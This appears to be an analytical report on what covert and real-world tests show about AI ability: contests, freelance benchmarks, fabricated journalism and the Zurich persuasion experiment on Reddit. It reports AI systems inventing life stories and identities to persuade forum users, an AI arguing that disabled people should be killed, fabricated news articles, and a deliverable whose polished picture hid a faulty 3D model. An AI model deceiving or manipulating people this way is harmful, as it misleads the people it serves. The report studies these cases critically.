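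Weco does not appear to have publicly identified Aiden as an agent while the contest was running. Aiden submitted its work through the account of a Weco engineer, dexhunter, whose profile now says so. One submission from the time, dexhunter's *Record*, describes the techniques and tests without mentioning an agent. When another entrant pointed out a possible timing problem, the reply from the account mentioned "our local H100 runs", which a human entrant could also have written. Other submissions may have disclosed the agent, and Weco may have told OpenAI privately.

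If OpenAI knew, it did not say so after the contest. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises one of dexhunter's submissions and credits the account, without mentioning Aiden. It also discusses coding agents at length and reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using them. OpenAI's contest terms exclude entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Read literally, that could rule out much of what entrants did, but OpenAI evidently did not apply it that way. Still, the difference between a person using an agent and an agent working through a person's account matters to an employer looking for people to hire.

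### What secrecy adds when a computer keeps score

Software checks CTF flags and AtCoder programs the same way whether a person or an AI submits them. Hiding the source kept markers' prejudice out of the Reading exams, but these contests have no markers. An announced entry therefore gives almost the same evidence of capability as a hidden one, and it lets organisers record the AI separately and leave the human rankings and prizes untouched.

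Secrecy still matters in an automatically scored contest if other people can influence the score. In the defence competitions, for example, attackers choose whom to attack and how. Organisers can also adapt an open contest to the AI, as Palisade did when it chose tasks that were easy for agents to work on. An agent that enters an ordinary contest gets the same tasks as everyone else, including the ones that don't suit it.

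Besides the automatic score, Parameter Golf involved human judgement, because entrants decided whose work to build on. They often chose Aiden's. Jiang measured this with a version of the h-index, which is normally used for scientific citations. Ten of Aiden's submissions each had at least ten citations from other submissions, while the next contributor's index was seven. Jiang doesn't explain how he counted the citations. The best case for secrecy in the contest is that it made this judgement blind, since entrants who thought they were reading an engineer's work had no reason to favour or avoid it for being machine-made.

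Luck also affects automatic scores. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents in which the same agent's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks out of 58 between runs. Teams may submit once a day. If a team submits an unchanged agent for 30 days and reports the best score, that score will on average be about three tasks above the agent's true level. To guard against such luck, Parameter Golf required a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 BPB. The standard deviation between repeated training runs in the dexhunter submission was only 0.0006.

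The larger difficulty is that human competitors may also be using AI, so a system that beats most of the human teams may only have beaten other people's agents. By early 2026 many CTF teams were running groups of agents coordinated by another model, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). The contest organiser sylvie reports a widespread view that no team could place well in one major qualifier that year without using AI to solve tasks. Another contest, KalmarCTF, had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they had used little AI, but it offered no prizes for that scoreboard and relied on the teams' honesty.

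### Compute, speed and parallel attempts

Contest rules assume that competitors have human limits. The Airbnb contest capped teams at five people, but a cap on people does not limit the number of copies of a model. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude on different tasks at once in the Hack The Box contest and says that adding agents is arguably easier than finding more human experts. Earlier, after AlphaStar beat two professional players in laboratory games, critics objected to its superhuman speed and precision, so DeepMind restricted its reflexes before it joined the public league.

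During AtCoder's four-hour contest, ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of around $1,300. It generated several programs in parallel, kept the best and learned from the rest. No human entrant could write and test programs at that rate, whatever their budget. OpenAI's system for the 2026 finals also increased its computing power during the match, but The Decoder does not give the amount, so the cost of the victory is unknown.

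Unequal computing power affected the people in Parameter Golf too. In a submission titled *RECORD*, one entrant ran another's code unchanged because the original author could not get the chips to test it, and asked that any record go to that author. The sponsor, Runpod, reports that entrants redeemed 2,700 credit codes and used about $250,000 of computing time, or roughly $92 per code. If Aiden's machine had eight chips, like the contest's own, it used about 4,200 chip-hours in 22 days. At a typical rental price of around $3 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $13,000.

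Jiang replies to the suspicion that Aiden won by brute force. He estimates that it used at most 4% of the contest's visible computing power and made about 15% of the records. He also says that 28% of its submissions reached the leaderboard (which implies about 25 submissions), compared with about 2% of all submissions. But the contest had about a thousand participants, so the average participant would have had about 0.1% of the computing power. On his figures, Aiden may have had up to forty times that much.

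Some agents have used far more compute than Aiden did. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. In two weeks they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The better one cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

Whether such advantages are unfair depends on what the tester wants to claim. A test of what damage an attacker could do with AI should allow parallel copies and a large budget, because an attacker could use them too. But if the tester claims that a system reasons better than the people it beat, those advantages could also explain the result. A contest could separate better reasoning from greater resources by also ranking entrants within a fixed computing budget. In Parameter Golf, the sponsors' credits would have been a natural limit.

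## Freelance work and paying clients

A freelancer has to find a client, work out what the client wants, and deliver something the client will pay for, often after several revisions. An unannounced test on a freelance market would therefore cover much more of a real job than an exam or a contest. No published study appears to have run such a test from first bid to final payment. The best evidence comes from researchers who gave old freelance jobs to AI offline.

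### What a full test would involve

Upwork is one of the largest freelance markets. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) describes how hiring works there. Clients post jobs and receive proposals, or they search profiles and invite people to apply. A profile shows the freelancer's education, past work, ratings and hourly rate. When a contract ends, the client can leave a score and written feedback, which future clients will see.

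In the ideal test, an AI system would have its own account and apply for jobs without anyone picking out easy ones for it. It would read the brief, ask the client about anything unclear, deliver the work on time and revise it on request. The client, who would not know that the freelancer was an AI, would then decide whether to pay in full, what rating to give and whether to hire the freelancer again. For comparison, human freelancers with similar profiles would apply for similar jobs. The testers would fix the number of bids in advance and record all human help.

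Such a test would be slow because few proposals get replies. *The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026) gives a reply rate of 5.1%. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would get about 50 replies, and not every reply leads to a job. A new account with no reviews would presumably do worse. Testers could avoid the problem by working with an established agency that assigns each incoming job at random to a person or an AI. Clients would then see the same reputation in either case, but the test would no longer show whether an AI can win work by itself.

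The main obstacles are platform rules, possible harm to clients and the risk of committing fraud. Freelance platforms generally check identities and forbid false ones, so creating an account for an invented freelancer breaks the rules. The University of Reading could create accounts for 33 invented students because it ran the exams itself, but an outsider would need the platform's cooperation. Clients also have more to lose than exam markers. They might miss a deadline, unknowingly share confidential files with an AI company or build something from a faulty design. Taking their money while lying about who does the work could also be fraud, and a refund would not make up for all the harm.

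*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) avoids these problems by simulating a market in which AI agents with hidden skill levels and public reputations compete for work. The simulation can show how agents might compete on price, but no real client judges their work.

Submitting AI work to clients has become technically easier. Upwork (2026) told investors that freelancers can now send proposals, messages and finished work to clients without leaving their AI tools. This would also make it harder to find a comparison group of freelancers who work without AI.

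### Upwork's simple jobs

In 2025, Upwork used 322 of the millions of finished jobs in its records to test AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rabinovich (2025) explains in *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that the company chose simple, well-defined jobs that the agents had a reasonable chance of completing. Nearly all of them cost less than $500, and simple jobs like these account for less than 6% of what clients spend on Upwork.

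The company set specific criteria for each job. Expert freelancers checked whether the agent had met all of them without help, and checked again after each round of human feedback. The criteria did not cover tone or style, so Rabinovich warns that a "complete" job may still be worse than what a professional would deliver.

Working alone, the agents did best on web development, software and data analysis. Feedback raised completion rates by up to 70% in relative terms. The gains reached 17 percentage points in writing, translation and marketing, and 23 in engineering and architecture. Rabinovich doesn't give the completion rates. If the 70% and the 23 points describe the same agent and the same jobs, that agent completed about 33% of the jobs alone and 56% with feedback.

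Upwork earns its money from human freelancers, and Rabinovich presents the result as proof that AI needs them. The feedback probably helped, but an agent might also improve by trying again without it or by getting criticism from another AI. Rabinovich doesn't mention testing either alternative.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI. Its standard is stricter, because an AI's work passes only if it satisfies the brief at least as well as a professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it.

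To build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample included the brief, the client's files and the finished product. The team added projects from other sources and ended up with 240, in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

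The AI gets the brief and the files and produces its version without contacting a client. Three people compare it with the professional's version, and the majority decides. They know which one came from the AI, so the submission is not blind and prejudice against AI could lower the scores. But many early failures were obvious. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of deliverables had technical faults such as corrupted or empty files, and some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

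Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement would have been high even by chance, because the judges rejected almost all the work. Two judges who each rejected a random 97% of it would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The team expects agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table's last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

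| System | Share of projects passed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The increase since 2025 is too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5% for Manus and from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5. AI companies have released stronger models since July, so the best rate is probably higher now.

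Some of the improvement came from giving the systems more resources. The original systems could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the 2026 tests, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Each system had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this process improved the results, which suggests that an AI could have given some of the feedback in Upwork's test.

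One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it. Anyone who opened the model could see that the picture was fake, but a busy client might have looked only at the picture, paid, and found the problem months later. Payment would therefore be an imperfect measure of quality even in the ideal test.

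The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that also passed too much work. The center adjusted it until it agreed with human verdicts on older models' work, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%.

The RLI scores are hard to compare with human performance because no second group of freelancers did the same jobs. Another professional would not score 100%, because some of their work would be worse than the original. The originals may also be unusually good, since experienced freelancers chose which samples to offer. A system could therefore match an average freelancer with a score well below 100%, but the average freelancer's score is unknown.

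The kind of work and the pass standard probably explain AI's better results in Upwork's test more than job price does. The median RLI project cost $200, so most RLI projects would also fall under Upwork's $500 limit. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models cannot yet transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours.

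### What a replay leaves out

Both tests begin after someone has won the job. On Freelancer.com, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), workers can send only a limited number of bids each month, and the site ranks those bids partly by workers' past reviews. Employers can also decide to hire nobody. A capable system without a reputation might therefore never be hired.

Applications written with AI help are a weaker sign of skill. Siddiq and Zhang cite one study in which AI made cover letters more closely tailored to each job, while tailoring became less useful for predicting who would hear back. They cite another in which AI narrowed the apparent gap between expert and less expert applicants. Even in a full test, the share of jobs won would therefore partly measure how well the system writes about itself.

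The briefs are also more complete than real ones. Mazeika and colleagues asked freelancers for missing files and explanations, and left out work that depends on talking to the client. On a live job, finding out what is missing is part of the work. A system that never asks questions has no disadvantage in a replay of past jobs, but it might build the wrong thing for a real client.

Leaving out revisions may instead make AI look less capable than it is. Human freelancers often get to revise a disappointing first version, and Upwork's results suggest that agents would benefit from this too. In the RLI, the critic can request changes, but its requests are guesses about what the client would dislike.

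A replay also does not measure a client's trust in the freelancer. A client may return to a freelancer who admits mistakes and keeps files private, even if someone else is slightly more skilled. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but for reasons like these they say that even high scores would not mean that AI can do digital jobs from start to finish.

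### The Margaux Blanchard articles

In 2025 several publications accepted articles from a freelance journalist, Margaux Blanchard, who apparently did not exist. In August the British trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets, including the magazine Wired and the news site Business Insider, had removed articles under that name on suspicion that AI had written them. Wired's article was about couples who held their weddings in the video game Minecraft. Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine Dispatch, had become suspicious of a pitch about a secretive training site in a former mining town in Colorado. He could find no evidence that the town existed.

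Wired later said that its editors became suspicious when the writer could not provide the details its payment system needed. Two AI detectors rated the article as probably written by a human, but after looking more closely at its contents and exchanging more emails with the writer, the editors were convinced that it was an AI fabrication. Wired admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked.

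This is weak evidence of capability, although it resembles the ideal test because real clients read a pitch, commissioned the work and accepted it without knowing its source. Nobody has published the number of pitches. If there were 200, six acceptances would be a success rate of 3%, and without a comparison group, readers still couldn't tell whether an unknown human writer would do better. It is also unclear how much a person helped by choosing topics, answering editors or rewriting drafts.

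The editors also thought they were buying true reporting, but the articles contained invented people and events, which made them worthless as journalism however well they read. Their acceptance showed that the text was plausible and the checks were weak, much as it did for SCIgen's nonsense papers. The public learns only about frauds that someone exposes, so more skilful ones may be missing from the record.

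### Demand and pay

Clients can now choose between hiring a freelancer and using AI themselves, so some people judge AI's quality by its effect on the freelance market. The first effects were small. A study of 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork found that ChatGPT's release reduced jobs by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% within a few months, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. High-quality freelancers lost the most, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*.

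Later figures show larger falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork jobs from 2025. In that count, writing jobs fell by 32%, translation jobs by 20%, and IT and networking jobs by 27%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork told investors early in 2026 that AI was reducing contracts of $500 or less.

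Ovcharenko counted 448,118 Upwork jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 14.2% fewer than in the first. Fixed-price jobs over $5,000 fell by 18.8% and those under $100 by only 12.2%, which is some evidence against the idea that AI is taking over the cheapest work first. However, Upwork reports that contracts of $100,000 or more rose by 7% in the year to the third quarter, and that spending per active client reached a record $5,418.

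Spending on Upwork freelancers with AI skills rose by 55% in a year, to $112 million, or about 12% of all spending on the platform, in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other jobs of the same kind posted in the same month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours, which suggests that clients were mostly paying for more work.

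Siddiq and Zhang studied how clients choose among freelancers, following 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to use each freelancer's profile and price to predict how many contracts that person would get, and calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. They compared these contributions before and after ChatGPT's release, across categories of work that differ in how much of the work AI can do. After the release, education, experience, ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less important in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones, while price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

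This fits the idea that AI has made freelancers' work more alike, so that clients see less reason to pay for an expert. But the freelancers may be using AI themselves, in which case the result describes people working with AI rather than AI working alone. Siddiq and Zhang also had most profile information only as of March 2026, and their sample excludes anyone who had closed their account by then.

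Total demand is even harder to interpret, because it can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI's work. Upwork told investors that people increasingly ask AI assistants instead of using search engines, and that this has disrupted one way clients find the site. More people may also be competing for each job. In a survey of 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. Siddiq and Zhang compare exposed with unexposed categories, which removes changes that affect every category equally but not those that affect some more than others.

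The fall in writing jobs would not show that AI writes as well as the freelancers it replaced, even if AI caused all of it. A client who used to pay $200 for a product description may accept a worse one from AI that costs almost nothing. The job disappears from Upwork whether or not the AI's description is as good, and nobody compares the two.

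## Undisclosed AI arguments on a debate forum

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people publicly record which arguments changed their minds. A member posts an opinion and invites others to challenge it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. Posters therefore assess the replies they receive.

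Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI is, without the knowledge or permission of the posters, the forum's moderators or Reddit. The researchers abandoned the paper after a public outcry, so the main account of their results is an anonymous draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

### How the experiment worked

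The team ran 34 accounts. Its software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had made from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. Replies in both conditions came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the third condition, "community aligned", the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

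The system wrote sixteen replies to every post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, with no human involved in the choice. One of the accounts then posted the winner, typically about fifteen minutes after the original post.

The draft says a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. The political scientist Kevin Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the team's advance plan allowed this review to happen "before or shortly after" posting. If a comment was unethical or revealed that an AI had written it, the researchers would delete it and drop the post from the study. The draft does not say how often they did so.

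The review let through comments from one account that described being a victim of statutory rape at 15 and another that wrote "as a Black man" to criticise Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and a former surrogate mother. The review also let through an argument that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

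### The delta rates

The draft gives the following results. The last column ranks each condition against "experts", frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 75th |
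| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% | |

Personalised replies did only about one percentage point better than generic ones. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points. Profiling the posters, which caused much of the later anger, may therefore have added nothing. The community-aligned replies did worst, but they came from one model, while the others came from a mix of models, so the extra training may not be the reason.

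These percentages cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the accounts commented, because the team excluded posts that were later deleted. Munger objects that the AI may have been most persuasive on the surviving posts, and that this could explain the whole effect. The exclusion may well have inflated the percentages, but it probably did not create the AI's lead. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the percentages imply about 70 deltas across the 478 posts. Even if none of the 583 excluded posts had produced a delta, the AI's rate would still be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a similar rate of 7.7%.

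Ho (2025) reports in the Washington Post that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The draft does not mention the bans. If it counted hidden comments as failures, it understated how persuasive the visible ones were.

The draft says no member raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum's rules discourage such accusations. When the moderators later revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Reddit, however, told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that its own systems had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

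### The human comparison group

The human rate covers all direct replies to posts, and the forum requires these replies to challenge the poster's view. The count favours people in one respect, because a reply gets credit for a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that follows it. The draft reports that the AI's lead remained after adjusting for how quickly comments appeared.

The larger problem is that more effort went into the AI's comments than into most human ones. The AI's typical comment was 226 words long and was chosen from sixteen candidates. Many human comments are a few lines typed in a spare moment, and Munger notes that very few people would write as much as the AI did. The comparison with experts partly addresses this, but even experts probably don't write sixteen versions of a comment. The result is therefore better evidence of how AI compares with the forum's ordinary comments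 than of how it compares with people who are trying their hardest.

Bots may have affected both the AI's persuasion rate and the human rate it was compared with. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025), Alpert and Adams of the University of Melbourne suggest that the AI may partly have been persuading other AIs. This could explain the AI's lead only if automated posters were common and favoured AI arguments over human ones. Any comments by other AIs that were counted as human would raise the human rate if they were good and lower it if they were spam. The draft found no significant difference between the human rate during the experiment and the rate the year before, but AI could have been present in both periods.

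### Invented life stories

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had let the moderators release. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The Decoder links the invented identities to the personalised condition, but that condition covered only about a third of the posts. If it also accounted for a third of the comments, at least a fifth of the invented identities came from the other two conditions.

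The released comments can't show how much these stories contributed. The archive doesn't identify the condition or model behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed do not compare delta rates with and without a story. Such a comparison would be unreliable because the models chose when to invent a story, and may have done so on topics where posters were easier to persuade. The researchers could have settled the question with a fourth condition that banned invented experiences.

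Without that condition, it is doubtful that the delta rate measures skill in argument. An honest person who has never worked in a women's shelter can't claim to have done it, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from lying. Human commenters may lie too, but nobody knows how often. The AI also used other methods heavily. Three quarters of its comments cited outside sources, whereas earlier work that Jaidka and Ahmed cite found that most human counterarguments on the forum make no appeal to authority.

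### The complaint and the withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. They had asked the University of Zurich for an apology, stricter oversight and a recommendation against publishing the results. They also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

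The committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. After the complaint, the committee formally warned the lead researcher, but the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The university later denied responsibility, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

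Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and promised not to publish the results or use the data again.

Before that, they had defended the study. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made it unfeasible and that the topic's importance justified breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. In an email to the technology site Engadget, quoted by Notebookcheck, they said the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. They had also falsely told one of their models that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics.

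Posters might respond differently to a comment they knew came from an AI, which is some reason to keep the test secret from them. It is not a reason to keep it from the moderators, since the university's leaders at Reading approved a similar secret test without spoiling it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the moderators to the administrators of a school, whose permission a researcher would need. She would also have required the team to debrief participants and let them withdraw their data. The moderators told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but would not accept researchers manipulating members.

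### Persuasion studies with consenting participants

OpenAI had already tested its models on material from the same forum without posting there. According to Alpert and Adams, it used a downloaded copy of discussions and recruited people to judge the arguments. This avoids deceiving anyone, but the judges are rating arguments about someone else's opinion, so the test doesn't directly measure whether an argument would persuade a poster to give up their own.

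Live conversations with paid volunteers resemble the forum more closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants agreed to take part but were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved their ratings about 13 points further, ordinary paid participants 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3.

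The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They had good reasons to try hard, which largely answers the objection about effort that weakens the Reddit result. In both studies, AI was more persuasive than both ordinary and skilled people. The ratios are not comparable, though, because a delta is a yes-or-no award and Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement on a scale.

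The later study also helps explain the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People who relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

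This suggests that the Reddit AI could have won many of its deltas without inventing a life story, because its comments were long and full of information. The comparison is indirect, though, because the stories told by Hackenburg and colleagues' human persuaders were not invented and tailored by a machine. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025), a summary of two large studies, also reports that chatbots persuaded people more by supplying factual claims, some of them fabricated, than by tailoring arguments. However, Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier trial in which AI's advantage over human debaters shrank when the AI had no personal information.

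Disclosing that the commenter was an AI might not have lowered the delta rate, so secrecy may not have been necessary. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that experiments at Stanford found people more receptive to opposing arguments they believed came from AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 British participants, that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but posters on r/ChangeMyView already know that commenters are trying to persuade them. Still, members of a forum that bans undisclosed AI may be less receptive to AI arguments than people recruited for experiments.

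Researchers can also conceal things from people who have agreed to be in a study. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested 2,012 participants in a shopping task where a chatbot covertly steered some of them towards sponsored products. Most of these did not notice the steering, and the researchers told them everything afterwards. But such studies can't show how people behave in a community they joined for their own reasons, and this was the Zurich team's best argument for a field experiment.

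Another advantage of recruiting participants is that researchers can contact them again. A delta records what a poster thought during the discussion, and the Zurich team's draft reports no follow-up. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments about elections, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

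## What a pass does and does not measure

When assessors accept AI work, concluding that the AI can do that kind of work requires several assumptions. The verdict must reflect the quality of the work, and good work on a small sample must imply ability at the rest of the job. The AI and the comparison group must each have worked without outside help, and the public must also hear about failed attempts. Some of the cases satisfy these assumptions much better than others.

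### How much one acceptance proves

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS tested how consistent their reviewing was by sending copies of a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew that a second copy existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers for which verdicts could be compared, or 23.0%. If each committee had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

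Reviewing was better than a lottery, but not by much. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a similar result for an earlier experiment at the 2014 conference.

The 23.0% figure is approximate. It counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and without them the rate would be 26.6%. But some authors wrote a careful reply only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have made the two verdicts more likely to differ.

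The experiment shows how much one acceptance should change someone's opinion of a paper. Overall, a submission had a 22.7% chance of acceptance by a given committee. That chance rose to 49.4% if the other committee had accepted it and fell to 14.9% if the other committee had rejected it.

A simple model turns this into a statement about quality. Suppose a quarter of submissions are strong, and a committee accepts 65% of strong papers and 8.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both the acceptance rate and the disagreement rate that Beygelzimer and colleagues found. The chance that an accepted paper is strong is then

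P(strong | accepted) = (0.25 × 0.65) / (0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.085) ≈ 0.72

One acceptance thus raises the chance that a paper is strong from 25% to 72%. The result is lower if the starting estimate is lower. If only 5% of an AI system's papers are strong, one acceptance raises the chance to 29%, and it would take a second acceptance, by an independent committee, to raise it to about 75%.

Acceptance at a less selective venue is much weaker evidence. The workshop used to test The AI Scientist accepted 70% of submissions. If a quarter of the submissions were strong and the workshop accepted all of them, it must also have accepted 60% of the rest. An acceptance there would raise the sceptic's probability that a paper is strong from 5% to only about 8%.

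High rankings are even less repeatable than acceptances. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. Intology's claim that Zochi's paper scored in the top 8.2% at ACL therefore adds less evidence beyond the acceptance than it seems to.

More verdicts reduce this kind of noise. One generous marker at Reading could not have produced GPT-4's lead across 63 scripts. Programming contests have little of this noise because their scoring software gives the same program nearly the same score each time. But averaging does not remove an error that most assessors share. Two committees could both have accepted the AI Scientist's best paper without noticing that its test data overlapped with its training data. Their agreement would show that the verdict was repeatable, but the paper's conclusion would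 still be unsupported.

### Tests built for people

An exam samples a small part of what a student knows, and the university infers the rest. At Reading, a student who answered four short questions well got credit for a whole module. The inference is usually right for people, because someone who can answer those questions has generally learned the related material.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why correct answers that show understanding in a person may not show it in a model. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. The paper calls a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding a "keystone". A person who answers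 all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A model that does so may still have misunderstood it in a way no person would, which the keystone was not designed to detect.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. It also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where guessing counts as 100%. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

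The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. Teachers may doubt this, since students memorise definitions too. Newer models probably also make fewer mistakes in using concepts they can define. But whatever the failure rate, an exam result supports the same conclusion about a model as about a student only if the model has no gaps that the exam's designers never had to consider in students.

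Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, express a similar requirement in the language of psychological testing. They say a test must have "measurement invariance" before anyone uses it to compare groups:

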